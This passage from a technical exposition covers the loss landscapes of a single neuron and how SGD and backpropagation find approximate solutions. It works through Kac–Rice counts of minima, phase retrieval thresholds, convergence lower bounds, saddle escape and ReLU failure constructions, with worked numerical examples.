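A sharper method counts the stationary points directly, as an average over random data sets. Start with one weight, and let g(w) be the slope of the loss. Where g crosses zero at w₀, it is nearly a straight line with slope g′(w₀). It therefore stays between −ε and ε on an interval of length 2ε/|g′(w₀)|. Integrating |g′(w)|/2ε over all w with |g(w)| < ε gives 1 for each crossing, so the integral counts the stationary points. Letting ε go to zero and averaging over the data gives the Kac–Rice formula. In d dimensions it reads

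E[number of stationary points] = ∫ p_w(0) · E[ |det H(w)| given ∇L̂(w) = 0 ] dw

where p_w(0) is the probability density of a zero gradient at w, and H(w) is the Hessian. Restricting the inner expectation to Hessians without negative eigenvalues counts minima only.

We can check this on a parabola whose slope at w is bw − a, where a is a standard Gaussian number and b is fixed. The slope's density at zero is φ(bw), where φ is the standard Gaussian density, and the second derivative is b. The integral of φ(bw)|b| over all w is 1, which matches the parabola's one stationary point.

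For a neuron, the integral is difficult to evaluate because it involves the determinant of a large random matrix. Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli (2019), in *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models*, evaluated it for a single unit with squared loss, realizable labels and Gaussian inputs. They keep w and v on the unit sphere and let n and d grow with the ratio n/d fixed above 1. The straight line from w to v leaves the sphere, so the result of Auer and colleagues does not rule out spurious minima here.

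At a given w, the gradient and Hessian depend on the data mainly through the pairs (w·xᵢ, v·xᵢ). The calculation fixes a distribution for these pairs and uses random-matrix theory to find the Hessian's determinant. It then maximises over all distributions, with a penalty for those that Gaussian inputs are unlikely to produce. The resulting expected number of points has the form e^(cd), where c is called the complexity. If c is negative, this number shrinks to zero as d grows, so a data set almost never has such points. If c is positive, it grows exponentially.

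But a few unusual data sets can make the average large. If one data set in e^d had e^(2d) minima and the rest had none, the average would be e^d, even though almost every data set would have no minima. Maillard and colleagues therefore give another formula, based on the average of the logarithm, for the typical number. They prove the formula for the average number for smooth activations such as the sigmoid and tanh. They derive the formula for the typical number with the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, though later proofs have confirmed its answers in many other problems. They did not determine which activations and ratios n/d make the complexity positive. Tsironis and Moustakas (2025), in a paper also called *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models*, extend the average count to correlated Gaussian inputs, under a technical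 hypothesis.

Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, use the same approach to remove the logarithm from the sample size. They bound the expected number of local minima for Gaussian inputs and smooth losses, and give conditions under which this number stops growing exponentially once n/d exceeds a constant. Under these conditions, all minima except certain degenerate ones excluded by the theorem have the same training error and the same distance from v in the limit. Montanari and Saeed expect only one minimum to remain, but do not prove it.

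Their worked example is a linear unit with the Tukey loss, which levels off for large errors and so ignores gross outliers. In simulations with d = 200, they ran gradient descent from 30 random starts on each of 30 data sets. All starts led to the same minimum when n/d was above a threshold that depends on the noise, and to very different minima when it was below. The proved threshold is higher than the one in the simulations, and their formula for its exact location is a conjecture.

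### Phase retrieval: when do the minima disappear?

The square activation is a good test case because its loss can have spurious minima on realizable data. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, counted the minima for Gaussian inputs and weights on the unit sphere. They divide the squared error on each example by 0.01 + (v·x)² so that a few examples with very large labels do not dominate. Their thresholds therefore apply to this normalised loss, not the plain squared loss.

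They sort the minima by their overlap with the target, w·v. The most important case is zero overlap, since a random starting point in high dimension is nearly perpendicular to v. When n/d is small, the formula predicts exponentially many minima there, with losses in a narrow band. As n/d grows, these minima first become unstable and then disappear:

| n/d | Change at zero overlap |
|---|---|
| 2.76 | The minima with the highest loss become unstable |
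| 4.39 | The minima with the lowest loss become unstable, so none is stable any more |
| 7.49 | The complexity becomes negative, so the count itself rules out minima |

The count can include unstable points because it is only an upper bound on the number of minima. The formula accounts for the overall distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues and the curvature directly towards v, but it can miss a single negative eigenvalue. Maillard and colleagues look for that eigenvalue separately with random-matrix theory. For n/d between 4.39 and 7.49, they find that every supposed minimum is a saddle with one downhill direction, which is partly aligned with v. At n/d = 6.5, the complexity is still positive, at about 0.007. Even at d = 512, this would amount to only e^3.6, or about 36 points, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than exponentially.

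Without the requirement on the curvature towards v, the count includes saddles with a few downhill directions, and its complexity at zero overlap stays positive for every finite n/d.

To compare these predictions with training, Maillard and colleagues ran gradient descent on all examples at once with d = 512. They did 1,000 to 2,400 runs per setting and counted a run as successful if its final overlap with v exceeded 0.99 in absolute value. They held the overlap fixed for the first 60,000 steps and then released it, because plain gradient descent would have been misleading at this size. A random start has an overlap of about 1/√512 ≈ 0.04, which an early instability can amplify before the run gets stuck. In the limit of infinite d, the initial overlap is too small for this to happen in any fixed time.

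When gradient descent started from zero overlap, its success rate passed one half close to the ratio at which the most numerous minima become unstable. This ratio lies between 2.76 and 4.39, and an earlier analysis of the same loss put the transition at about 4.0. Gradient descent therefore succeeds at ratios well below 7.49, the ratio at which the count rules out minima. The failed runs end at losses near the predicted typical value, and the eigenvalues of their Hessians follow the predicted distribution. At these points, the unit's outputs agree well with many of the labels even though its weights are perpendicular to v, so a good fit to the training data does not indicate that the direction is right.

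The agreement is weaker for runs that start with a positive overlap, which succeed at smaller n/d than the theory predicts. A clear gap remains even after correcting for the drift of failed runs towards v. Maillard and colleagues suspect that it comes from finite-size effects and from using average instead of typical counts.

Not all of this is proved. The paper describes its starting formulas as essentially rigorous. The thresholds come from reducing these formulas to a few numerical parameters, with the level of rigour usual in theoretical physics. The link to gradient descent rests on the plausible hypothesis, supported by simulations, that runs get trapped in the most numerous minima. Earlier work had established that the minima of this loss disappear at some finite n/d.

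### A convex region around the target

A method that starts close enough to v can succeed even if the loss has spurious minima elsewhere. Das, Chatterjee and Batra (2026), in *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes*, prove that for many activations the population loss is convex within a distance R of v, where R does not shrink as d grows. They assume standard Gaussian inputs, a known activation, and a target of length 1. Their examples include the sigmoid, tanh, the square, and two activations common in language models, GELU and Swish. GELU and Swish resemble a smoothed ReLU but dip slightly below zero for negative inputs, so they are not increasing everywhere.

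The proof begins at v, where the residual part of the Hessian averages to zero. With z a standard Gaussian number, the curvature there is E[z²σ′(z)²] in the direction of v and E[σ′(z)²] in every perpendicular direction. Let μ be the smaller of the two. Neither depends on d. Moving from v to w changes the curvature in any direction by at most

3√15 · M₁M₂ · ‖w − v‖

where M₁ and M₂ bound the typical size of σ′ and σ″ near v, measured by fourth moments. If R is small enough to keep this change below μ/2, the curvature is at least μ/2 throughout the ball of radius R.

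For the square, the two curvatures at v are 12 and 4, so μ = 4 and the condition gives R ≈ 0.03. This radius is conservative, since on the line from v to the origin the curvature stays positive in every direction until the distance from v reaches about 0.42.

A random start in high dimension would almost never land in such a small ball. Das and colleagues use a spectral start instead. They form the average of y²xxᵀ over the data and take its leading eigenvector, the direction in which this matrix is largest. If the noise has variance s², the expected matrix is

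(E[σ(z)²] + s²) I + E[(σ²)″(z)] vvᵀ

The first part is the same in all directions, so if the coefficient of vvᵀ is positive, the leading eigenvector is v or −v. For the square activation, the matrix has eigenvalue 15 + s² along v and 3 + s² in every direction orthogonal to v, so the leading eigenvalue is clearly separated from the rest. When the activation is not symmetric, one must still choose between v and −v.

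A version of the procedure also works when an adversary inspects all the examples and changes a fraction ε of them, inputs as well as labels, as long as ε is below a certain constant. Das and colleagues replace the ordinary eigenvector calculation with a robust one, which estimates v to within a distance of order ε^(1/4). For small enough ε, the estimate lies inside the convex region. They then run gradient descent with robust estimates of the average gradient, which reduces the error to order s√ε. With 1% of the examples corrupted, ε^(1/4) is about 0.32 and √ε is 0.1, ignoring constants. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to d, up to logarithmic factors, and the running time in proportion to nd.

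For increasing activations and Gaussian noise, an earlier method reaches the smaller error s·ε·log(1/ε), the best possible, but has no running-time guarantee. For GELU and Swish, Das and colleagues give the first efficient method with any guarantee of this kind. Their theorem gives no count of the minima outside the convex region and does not cover the ReLU, which has no second derivative at zero.

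## How do SGD and backpropagation find approximate solutions?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) fits a neuron by repeatedly adjusting its weights. At each step, it picks one or a few examples, calculates how the loss on them changes with each weight, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers that loss. Backpropagation computes these rates of change exactly, but the solution is still approximate because each step uses only part of the data, the number of steps is finite, and the steps can end at a point that is not the global minimum.

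### The update for one unit

The loss on one example is ½(σ(w·x) − y)². A change in the weight w_j affects this loss in three stages. The weighted sum changes at the rate x_j, the output changes with the sum at the rate σ′(w·x), and the loss changes with the output at the rate σ(w·x) − y. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss is the product of the three rates. SGD moves every weight against its derivative:

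w ← w − η(σ(w·x) − y) σ′(w·x) x

The positive number η is the step size, or learning rate. The rest of the update has three factors:

- **Error**, σ(w·x) − y. For an increasing activation, its sign decides the direction. If the output is too high, the update lowers the weighted sum.
- **Slope**, σ′(w·x). This is how strongly the output responds to the weighted sum. Where the activation is flat, the weights hardly move.
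- **Input**, x. Weights on large inputs move the most, and a weight whose input is zero does not move at all.

A small value of any one factor makes the whole update small, so a saturated unit hardly learns even when its error is large.

If SGD draws each example uniformly at random, its average update over the possible draws is −η∇L̂(w), the step that gradient descent would take using the whole data set. The steps therefore point downhill on average, although a single step can raise the loss.

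In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced a method for finding where a function crosses a given level by taking small steps based on measurements that contain random error. SGD is their method applied to the gradient of a loss, with zero as the level. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff used the update w ← w − η(w·x − y)x to train a linear unit. The slope σ′ does not appear in this update because it is 1 for the identity activation. The delta rule includes the slope for other differentiable activations. It cannot train a unit with the perceptron's step activation, because the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which extends the delta rule to networks with several layers and which other researchers had derived earlier.

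### Backpropagation

For one unit, backpropagation is the chain rule worked from the output back to the weights. A forward pass computes the weighted sum z = w·x and the output σ(z), and stores both. The backward pass starts from the error and multiplies it by the slope:

δ = (σ(z) − y) σ′(z)

This δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weighted sum. Multiplying it by each of the d inputs gives the derivative for the corresponding weight. For a sigmoid, the slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so the stored output is enough to compute it.

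With more layers, many weights affect the loss through the same later units. Backpropagation computes the shared part of the chain-rule product once and reuses it. An example is a network with one input, two sigmoid hidden units and a linear output unit, where the input is 2 and the label is 1.

| Quantity | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight u from the input | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weighted sum, 2u | 1 | −1 |
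| Output h | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Weight c to the output unit | 2 | −1 |
| Derivative for c: error × h | 0.141 | 0.052 |
| δ: error × c × slope | 0.076 | −0.038 |
| Derivative for u: δ × 2 | 0.152 | −0.076 |

The forward pass fills in the rows down to c and gives the network's output, 2 × 0.731 − 0.269 = 1.193, so the error is 0.193. The backward pass fills in the last three rows. For each hidden unit, it multiplies the error by the unit's outgoing weight and then by the unit's slope, which is 0.197 for both units. After one update of all four weights with η = 0.5, the output is 1.059 and the error falls to 0.059.

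We can check a derivative by changing one weight. Raising the first input weight from 0.5 to 0.501 raises the loss by 0.000152, which agrees with the derivative of 0.152. Checking every weight this way would take a separate forward pass for each one. Backpropagation finds all the derivatives with about as much computation as a few forward passes, however many weights there are.

These derivatives are exact for the given example, apart from rounding. A ReLU has no derivative at its kink, so programs use a conventional value there, usually zero. But an exact gradient only describes the loss near the current weights.

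### A run with two examples

The two examples that give a sigmoid unit a spurious minimum, (10, 0.55) and (0.7, 0.25), show how much this matters. Their summed squared error has its global minimum at w = 0.013 and the spurious one at w = −1.57, with a barrier between them that peaks at w = −0.53. The table traces the update with η = 0.1 from two starting points, alternating between the examples to make the steps easy to follow.

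| Step | Example | Derivative, start at 0 | w after step | Derivative, start at −1 | w after step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 10 | −0.1250 | 0.0125 | −0.00025 | −0.99998 |
| 2 | x = 0.7 | 0.0441 | 0.0081 | 0.01270 | −1.00124 |
| 3 | x = 10 | −0.0744 | 0.0155 | −0.00025 | −1.00122 |
| 4 | x = 0.7 | 0.0442 | 0.0111 | 0.01266 | −1.00249 |
| 5 | x = 10 | −0.0555 | 0.0167 | −0.00024 | −1.00246 |
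| 6 | x = 0.7 | 0.0443 | 0.0122 | 0.01263 | −1.00373 |

Starting from w = 0, the gradients for the two examples have opposite signs and similar sizes, and the weight soon alternates between about 0.013 and 0.017, close to the global minimum. At w = −1, the error on the example at x = 10 is eleven times larger than at w = 0, but the derivative of the loss on that example is 500 times smaller because the unit is saturated. Updates from the other example slowly decrease the weight. When SGD starts from w = −1 and draws examples at random, w reaches −1.56 after about 4,500 steps.

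SGD's random draws do not help w leave the spurious minimum. There, the error factor is nearly zero on the example at x = 0.7, and the slope factor is only about 0.00000015 on the example at x = 10. Both derivatives are below one millionth in size, so w barely moves on either draw. Even if SGD drew the example at x = 10 every time, w would need about 1.2 million steps to cross the barrier.

The noise is much stronger at the global minimum, where the two derivatives are about −0.044 and 0.044 and cancel only on average. From there, roughly 160 consecutive draws of the example at x = 0.7 would carry w over the barrier to the spurious minimum. That is too unlikely to matter in practice, but it is far more likely than a move in the opposite direction. The common idea that SGD's noise helps it escape bad minima therefore depends on the examples having different derivatives there. A ReLU unit with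 the examples (1, 1) and (−1, 2) shows this more clearly. At its spurious minimum, w = 1, it fits one example exactly and has zero slope on the other, so SGD never moves again.

### Step sizes, batches and starting points

The step size η controls how fast the search moves and how close to a minimum it settles. Near a minimum where the curvature is c, a full-batch step multiplies the distance to the minimum by about 1 − ηc, so the distance shrinks only if η is below 2/c. In the two-example problem, the curvature of the average loss is about 3.1 at the global minimum and 0.0086 at the spurious one. Full-batch gradient descent can therefore settle at the global minimum only if η is below 0.64. The spurious minimum stays stable until η exceeds about 230, so a step large enough to destabilise it would be far too large for gradient descent to settle at the global minimum.

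SGD with a fixed step size keeps moving even near a minimum, because the gradients of individual examples are not zero there. With random draws and η = 0.1, the weight in the two-example run fluctuates around 0.013 with a standard deviation of about 0.007. With η = 0.01, the standard deviation falls to about 0.002, but the search is slower. A common compromise is to start with large steps and shrink them. Robbins and Monro require the step sizes to have an infinite sum, so that the search can travel any distance, and their squares to have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. Steps proportional to 1/t, where t counts the updates, satisfy both conditions.

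Mini-batch SGD averages the gradients of several examples before each step. With B independent draws, the average has B times less variance than a single gradient, but each step takes B times as much computation. At w = 0 the derivatives −0.125 and 0.044 have a standard deviation of 0.084, which a batch of four would halve. Modern hardware processes the examples in a batch in parallel, so a larger batch often takes little extra time. A larger batch also reduces the random movement that could carry w over a low barrier.

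Training can use each example once or many times. In one-pass training, every example is new and independent of the current weights, so the average step follows the gradient of the population loss L, but the number of examples limits the number of steps. Repeated passes allow more steps, but they minimise the empirical loss L̂, and a very low L̂ can come from fitting noise in the labels. Many programs shuffle the data before each pass instead of drawing examples independently.

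The starting point can determine where the search ends on a non-convex loss, whereas on a convex loss it affects only how long the search takes. A quadratic unit started at w = 0 never changes under gradient descent because its slope is zero on every input. The same start gives a sigmoid unit its steepest slope, but very large starting weights can saturate it. In a network, two hidden units that start with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates and stay identical, so people start the weights at small random values.

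A simple protection against spurious minima is to run the search from several starting points and keep the weights with the lowest loss. Suppose we draw the starting weight for the two-example problem uniformly between −2 and 2. With small steps, the search reaches the spurious minimum if it starts to the left of −0.53, which has a probability of about 37%. The chance that ten independent starts all fail is about 1 in 20,000. But restarts quickly become less effective as the dimension grows. If we place copies of the two examples on each of 20 coordinate axes, a run succeeds only if all 20 weights start to the right of −0.53, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000.

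### Small gradients are what general theory guarantees

General theorems about SGD cover any loss that is smooth enough, but they guarantee only a small gradient. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, proved the basic result. Let β be an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes as the weights move, let τ² bound the variance of the random gradient, and let Δ be the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. If η is at most 1/β, one step changes the expected loss by at most

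−½η‖∇L(w)‖² + ½βη²τ²

The first term is the progress from moving downhill, and the second is the cost of noise. The total progress over N steps cannot exceed Δ plus the total cost of noise. Adding up the steps and dividing by ½ηN shows that the average squared gradient norm is at most

2Δ/(ηN) + βητ²

Small steps make the first term large, and large steps make the second term large. A step size proportional to 1/√N balances them and gives a bound of 2τ√(2βΔ/N) on the squared gradient norm. Because this bound shrinks like 1/√N, making the gradient ten times smaller can take 10,000 times as many steps.

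The bound is on an average over the run, so Ghadimi and Lan return the weights from a randomly chosen step instead of the last one. They obtain the same rate with suitable constant, decreasing or increasing step sizes. In one-pass training, N is also the number of examples, and the bound applies to the population loss.

With exact gradients, τ is zero and the squared gradient norm shrinks like 1/N. A theorem in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states that if the step size is at most 1/β, every limit point of gradient descent is stationary, though it may not be a local minimum.

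No method can improve the general rate for noisy gradients. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* that, in the worst case, every algorithm needs at least a constant times βΔτ²/ε⁴ random gradients to make the expected gradient norm at most ε. Their hard functions have a chain of about 1/ε² coordinates, and the gradient stays large until the algorithm has discovered a constant fraction of them. An exact gradient reveals at most one new coordinate. A noisy gradient reveals it only with probability of order ε²/τ², so each discovery takes about τ²/ε² attempts. Multiplying the number of coordinates by the number of attempts for each gives the ε⁻⁴ rate. For convex functions, the corresponding numbers add instead of multiplying, and the best method needs a number of gradients that grows only like ε⁻².

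Faster rates are possible under stronger assumptions, such as that each example's gradient changes smoothly with the weights, at least on average. This holds for sigmoid units with bounded inputs and labels. Methods that evaluate the same example at two weight vectors can then cancel part of the noise and reach a rate of ε⁻³, which Arjevani and colleagues prove is the best possible. In *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, Zhou (2026), with help from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, closed a long-standing gap for exact gradients by finding lower bounds that match the rates of known methods. The table shows how the number of gradient evaluations grows as ε shrinks, ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming in every row that the gradient changes at a bounded rate.

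| Gradients | Further assumption | Best possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | ε⁻² |
| Exact | Hessian changes at a bounded rate | ε^(−7/4) |
| Exact | Third derivatives change at a bounded rate | ε^(−5/3) |
| Random | Bounded variance | ε⁻⁴ |
| Random | Bounded variance, and each example's gradient is smooth on average | ε⁻³ |

These are worst cases over all smooth functions, and the hard functions need many dimensions. The loss of a particular neuron may be much easier. The theorems also do not cover every neuron, because a ReLU's slope jumps at zero and the curvature of a quadratic unit's loss has no upper bound unless the weights stay in a bounded region.

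The theorems for variants of SGD also guarantee a small gradient. Momentum methods add part of the previous steps to the current one, and *Generalized Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum Methods for Smooth Optimization* (2026) gives this guarantee for a family of them. Adam, a widely used variant, adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of its past gradients. Tyurin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *LongTails*, used AI agents to find more than 100 new convergence results with computer-checked proofs, including one for Adam when gradients are occasionally extremely large. If the noise has a finite moment of order α, with α between 1 and 2, Adam needs about ε^(−2−α/(α−1)) random gradients to reach a small gradient. For α = 2 this is the ε⁻⁴ rate, and for α = 1.5 it is ε⁻⁵.

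When a neuron is saturated, a small gradient is weak evidence that w is near a minimum. On the two-example data, the slope of the summed squared error at w = −20 is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, but w is not near any minimum, and the error is 0.365, nearly six times its lowest value of 0.064. A method that starts there meets the gradient target ε = 10⁻⁶ before taking a step. If it continued with η = 0.1, it would need about 200 million steps to leave the plateau and would then converge to the spurious minimum.

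The same weakness affects a procedure that Ghadimi and Lan propose for making the result more reliable. They run SGD several times and keep the weights with the smallest estimated gradient. On this data, the procedure would select w = −20 over weights close to the global minimum. They also mention choosing the weights with the lowest estimated loss, which suits a neuron better.

A guarantee that SGD reaches the global minimum has to account for the barriers. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) gives matching upper and lower bounds on the time this takes. The time depends mainly on the obstacles that are hardest to cross, and how hard they are to cross depends on both the shape of the loss and the noise. For the two-example neuron, the obstacle is a barrier next to a minimum where there is almost no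 noise.

### Escaping saddle points

A gradient can also be small because the weights are near a saddle. Strict saddles are easy to leave because the loss has negative curvature in at least one direction, so a small displacement in that direction grows.

A quadratic unit with two independent standard Gaussian inputs and target v = (1, 0) has a saddle point at w = (0, 0.577). The population loss there has curvature 4 in the direction of w and −4 in the direction of v. Gradient descent from any point (0, b) with b small and positive ends at this saddle, because by symmetry the first weight stays at 0. If the first weight starts at 0.001 instead, each step near the saddle multiplies it by 1 + 4η, where η is the step size. With η = 0.05 this factor is 1.2, and the weight reaches about 0.5 after about 35 steps.

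*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this result. If the starting point is random and η is below 1/β, gradient descent converges to any given strict saddle with probability zero. The starting points that lead to the saddle form a thin set, like the line of points (0, b), which has no area. The proof first shows this near the saddle, then extends it to all starting points by tracing the steps backwards. This works because, when η is below 1/β, a step never sends two different points to the same place.

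The theorem does not bound how long gradient descent takes to escape saddle points. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017), Du, Lee and colleagues constructed well-behaved functions on which escape takes exponentially long, even from natural random starts. Adding random perturbations to the weights avoids this delay.

Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, had already shown that noise in every direction is enough. They add a random vector of fixed length to each stochastic gradient. Their theorem requires every point to satisfy at least one of three conditions:

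- the gradient is large;
- some direction has clearly negative curvature;
- the point is close to a local minimum, around which the loss is strongly convex.

In the first two cases, the expected loss decreases within a limited number of steps. In the third, the weights stay near the minimum for a long time with high probability. SGD therefore comes close to some local minimum in a number of steps polynomial in the dimension and the other parameters.

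The spurious minimum at w = −1.57 meets the third condition, so the lemma that SGD stays near a good minimum applies there too. The plateau at w = −20 meets none of the conditions with constants of a useful size, because its gradient and curvature are both nearly zero and no minimum is close. The theorem therefore does not cover a saturating unit unless we restrict its weights to a region without such plateaus.

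Later work greatly reduced the number of steps. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, proved that perturbed gradient descent avoids strict saddles in about as many steps as ordinary gradient descent needs to find a small gradient. The extra factor grows only as a power of log d, where d is the dimension. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019), in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, extended this result to SGD. They showed that perturbed SGD finds an approximate second-order stationary point, where the gradient norm is at most ε and no curvature is below −√(ρε), with ρ bounding how fast the Hessian changes. Up to logarithmic factors, this takes ε⁻⁴ steps if each example's gradient is smooth, and dε⁻⁴ steps in general.

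This condition rules out clear saddles but not the plateau. At w = −20, the curvature of the summed squared error is about −2 × 10⁻⁷. With ε equal to the slope there, the condition allows curvature down to about −0.006, so perturbed SGD could stop there and still satisfy the theorem.

There are also limits on how accurately any efficient method can avoid saddles. Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos (2026) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* that finding an approximate second-order stationary point is PLS-complete, even on a two-dimensional square. A sequence of local improvements can solve any problem in the class PLS, but the sequence may be extremely long, and nobody knows an efficient method for the hardest of these problems, which are called PLS-complete. This result is consistent with the rates above because those running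 times are polynomial in 1/ε, while the hardness result allows ε to be exponentially small in the length of the problem's description.

### What more layers add

Adding layers can create spurious minima, even when the network can fit the data exactly. A single sigmoid unit has no spurious minima if some weights fit the labels exactly. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, proved that this guarantee does not extend to networks in general. Their theorem covers networks of any depth and width whose last hidden layer has at least two units, provided there are at least three examples and sufficiently many relative to the input dimension. For almost all inputs, some choice of labels gives the squared loss a local minimum that is not global. The activation needs only one point around which it is smooth and at which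 its value, slope and second derivative are all non-zero. The sigmoid meets this condition. These labels are special, but Ding and colleagues also found suboptimal minima for a set of labels with positive volume, in sigmoid networks with one input, more than five examples and a single hidden layer at least as wide as the number of examples. They also proved that, with only one or two examples, sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer have no such minima for a large class of activations. They conclude that the absence of bad minima may not explain why training wide networks succeeds, not that these networks are hard to train.

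## When does gradient descent recover the true weights?

From any starting point, gradient descent recovers the weights v of the unit that generated the labels if the activation's slope never falls below some positive number and the inputs vary in every direction. A ReLU is harder because its slope is zero when the weighted sum is negative. On badly chosen inputs, gradient descent on a ReLU almost always gets stuck, even when the labels contain no noise. If the inputs are spread around the origin and the dimension is high, it recovers v from nearly every small random start.

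Zero-mean label noise adds only a constant to the population loss, so it does not affect gradient descent on that loss. It does affect SGD, which can converge to the true weights v with a fixed step size only if the labels contain no noise.

### Activations whose slope stays above zero

A small step against the gradient brings w closer to v if the gradient has a positive inner product with w − v. Writing p = w·x and q = v·x for the two weighted sums, this inner product is

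∇L(w)·(w − v) = E[(σ(p) − σ(q)) σ′(p) (p − q)]

For an increasing activation, no term in the average is negative. This is why realizable labels produce no bad minima, but the terms could still be tiny. Yehudai and Shamir begin with the case where σ′ is at least γ > 0 everywhere. The outputs then differ by at least γ|p − q|, so each term is at least γ²(p − q)². Averaging over the inputs gives

∇L(w)·(w − v) ≥ γ² (w − v)ᵀΣ(w − v) ≥ γ²λ‖w − v‖²

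where Σ = E[xxᵀ] and λ is its smallest eigenvalue. If the inputs span all directions, λ is positive.

The new squared distance after a step of size η is

‖w − v‖² − 2η∇L(w)·(w − v) + η²‖∇L(w)‖²

The gradient's length is at most M‖w − v‖, where M depends on the largest slope and the size of the inputs. If η is at most γ²λ/M², the last term cancels at most half of the progress, and each step multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − ηγ²λ. The distance therefore shrinks geometrically from any starting point.

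The leaky ReLU, which has slope 1 for positive sums and a small slope such as 0.1 for negative ones, meets the condition. With standard Gaussian inputs we can take λ = M = 1. If the smaller slope is 0.1 and η = 0.01, each step is guaranteed to multiply the squared distance by at most 0.9999, so halving it takes at most about 6,900 steps. This bound is pessimistic because it uses the smaller slope for every input.

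A sigmoid's slope has no positive lower bound, but the argument still works for bounded inputs because the distance from w to v never grows, so the weighted sums stay bounded too. If ‖v‖ = 1, the inputs have length at most 1 and the search starts at w = 0, then every sum lies between −2 and 2, where the slope is at least 0.105. If the inputs can have length up to 20, the sums can reach ±40 and the guaranteed rate is far too small to be useful.

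### A ReLU that never learns some of its weights

The proof fails for a ReLU, and Yehudai and Shamir show that no proof can work for all input distributions. They construct a distribution with d equally likely inputs. Input i is sᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere, and sᵢ is either 1 or −1. The target weights are vᵢ = sᵢ/√d, so every label is 1/√d. If the starting weights wᵢ are drawn independently, they choose each sign sᵢ so that sᵢwᵢ is positive with probability at most ½.

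Only input i involves the weight wᵢ. If sᵢwᵢ starts at or below zero, the unit's output and slope on that input are both zero (taking the ReLU's slope at 0 to be 0), so the weight never moves, whatever the step size. Each such dead coordinate contributes (1/2d)(1/√d)² = 1/(2d²) to the population loss. If at least a quarter of the coordinates are dead, the loss stays at least 1/(8d), although zero loss is possible. With a symmetric initialization, about half the coordinates are dead, and training ends with about half the loss of a unit that always outputs zero.

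*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that once the set of examples with positive weighted sums stops changing, gradient descent on one ReLU is the same as linear regression on those examples. In the signed-coordinate construction, small steps never change this set, so the remaining examples have no influence.

Yehudai and Shamir state that at least a quarter of the coordinates are dead with probability at least 1 − e^(−d/4), but their argument gives only 1 − e^(−d/8). The number of live coordinates is a sum of d independent variables, each 0 or 1, with a mean of at most d/2. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that this sum exceeds d/2 by d/4 or more:

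exp(−2(d/4)²/d) = e^(−d/8)

The printed bound is false for a symmetric start with d = 100. The exact probability that fewer than 25 coordinates are dead is about 9 × 10⁻⁸, which exceeds the printed bound of 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Hoeffding's bound is 4 × 10⁻⁶. The error does not affect the conclusion, since failure is still almost certain in high dimension.

SGD can fail to recover the true weights even when the inputs are symmetric around zero. In *Finite-Sample Analysis of Learning High-Dimensional Single ReLU Neuron*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) study inputs that are eᵢ or −eᵢ with equal probability. Suppose the true weight vᵢ is positive but the learned weight wᵢ starts negative. At eᵢ the ReLU has zero slope, so wᵢ doesn't change. At −eᵢ the label is 0 and the output is positive, so wᵢ moves up towards 0 in ever smaller steps and never crosses it. They prove that SGD keeps a constant expected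 error on such data even without noise, while an update that leaves out the slope factor can make the error arbitrarily small.

For symmetric inputs, Wu and colleagues show that the population loss, measured from its minimum, always lies between ⅛ and ½ of (w − v)ᵀΣ(w − v), so the loss in this example is roughly bowl-shaped overall. SGD still gets stuck at wᵢ = 0 because the loss levels off there before reaching its minimum.

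### Spread-out inputs

Both constructions use inputs at isolated points. Yehudai and Shamir rule this out by requiring the projection of the inputs onto every plane containing w and v to have density at least β everywhere within a distance α of the origin. A standard Gaussian distribution satisfies this condition with the same α and β in every dimension.

They also require σ to be non-decreasing, with a slope of at least γ between 0 and 2α. The ReLU, the sigmoid and most other common activations meet this condition. It excludes periodic activations, for which gradient methods can fail even with Gaussian inputs.

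Let ‖v‖ = 1, and let θ be the angle between w and v. If ‖w‖ ≤ 2 and θ is at most π − δ for some positive δ, Yehudai and Shamir prove that

∇L(w)·(w − v) ≥ (α⁴βγ²/8√2) sin³(δ/4) ‖w − v‖²

The proof again uses the fact that no input contributes negatively to the average of (σ(p) − σ(q))σ′(p)(p − q), because the first and last factors never have opposite signs. Discarding inputs can therefore only lower the average.

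The proof uses only inputs for which both weighted sums, p and q, are positive and whose projection onto the plane of w and v lies within α of the origin. On these inputs the slopes are at least γ, so each term is at least γ²(p − q)². Their projections fill a slice of a disc with an opening angle of π − θ. The density is at least β throughout this slice, so the remaining step is to calculate how much the inputs in it vary in the direction of w − v.

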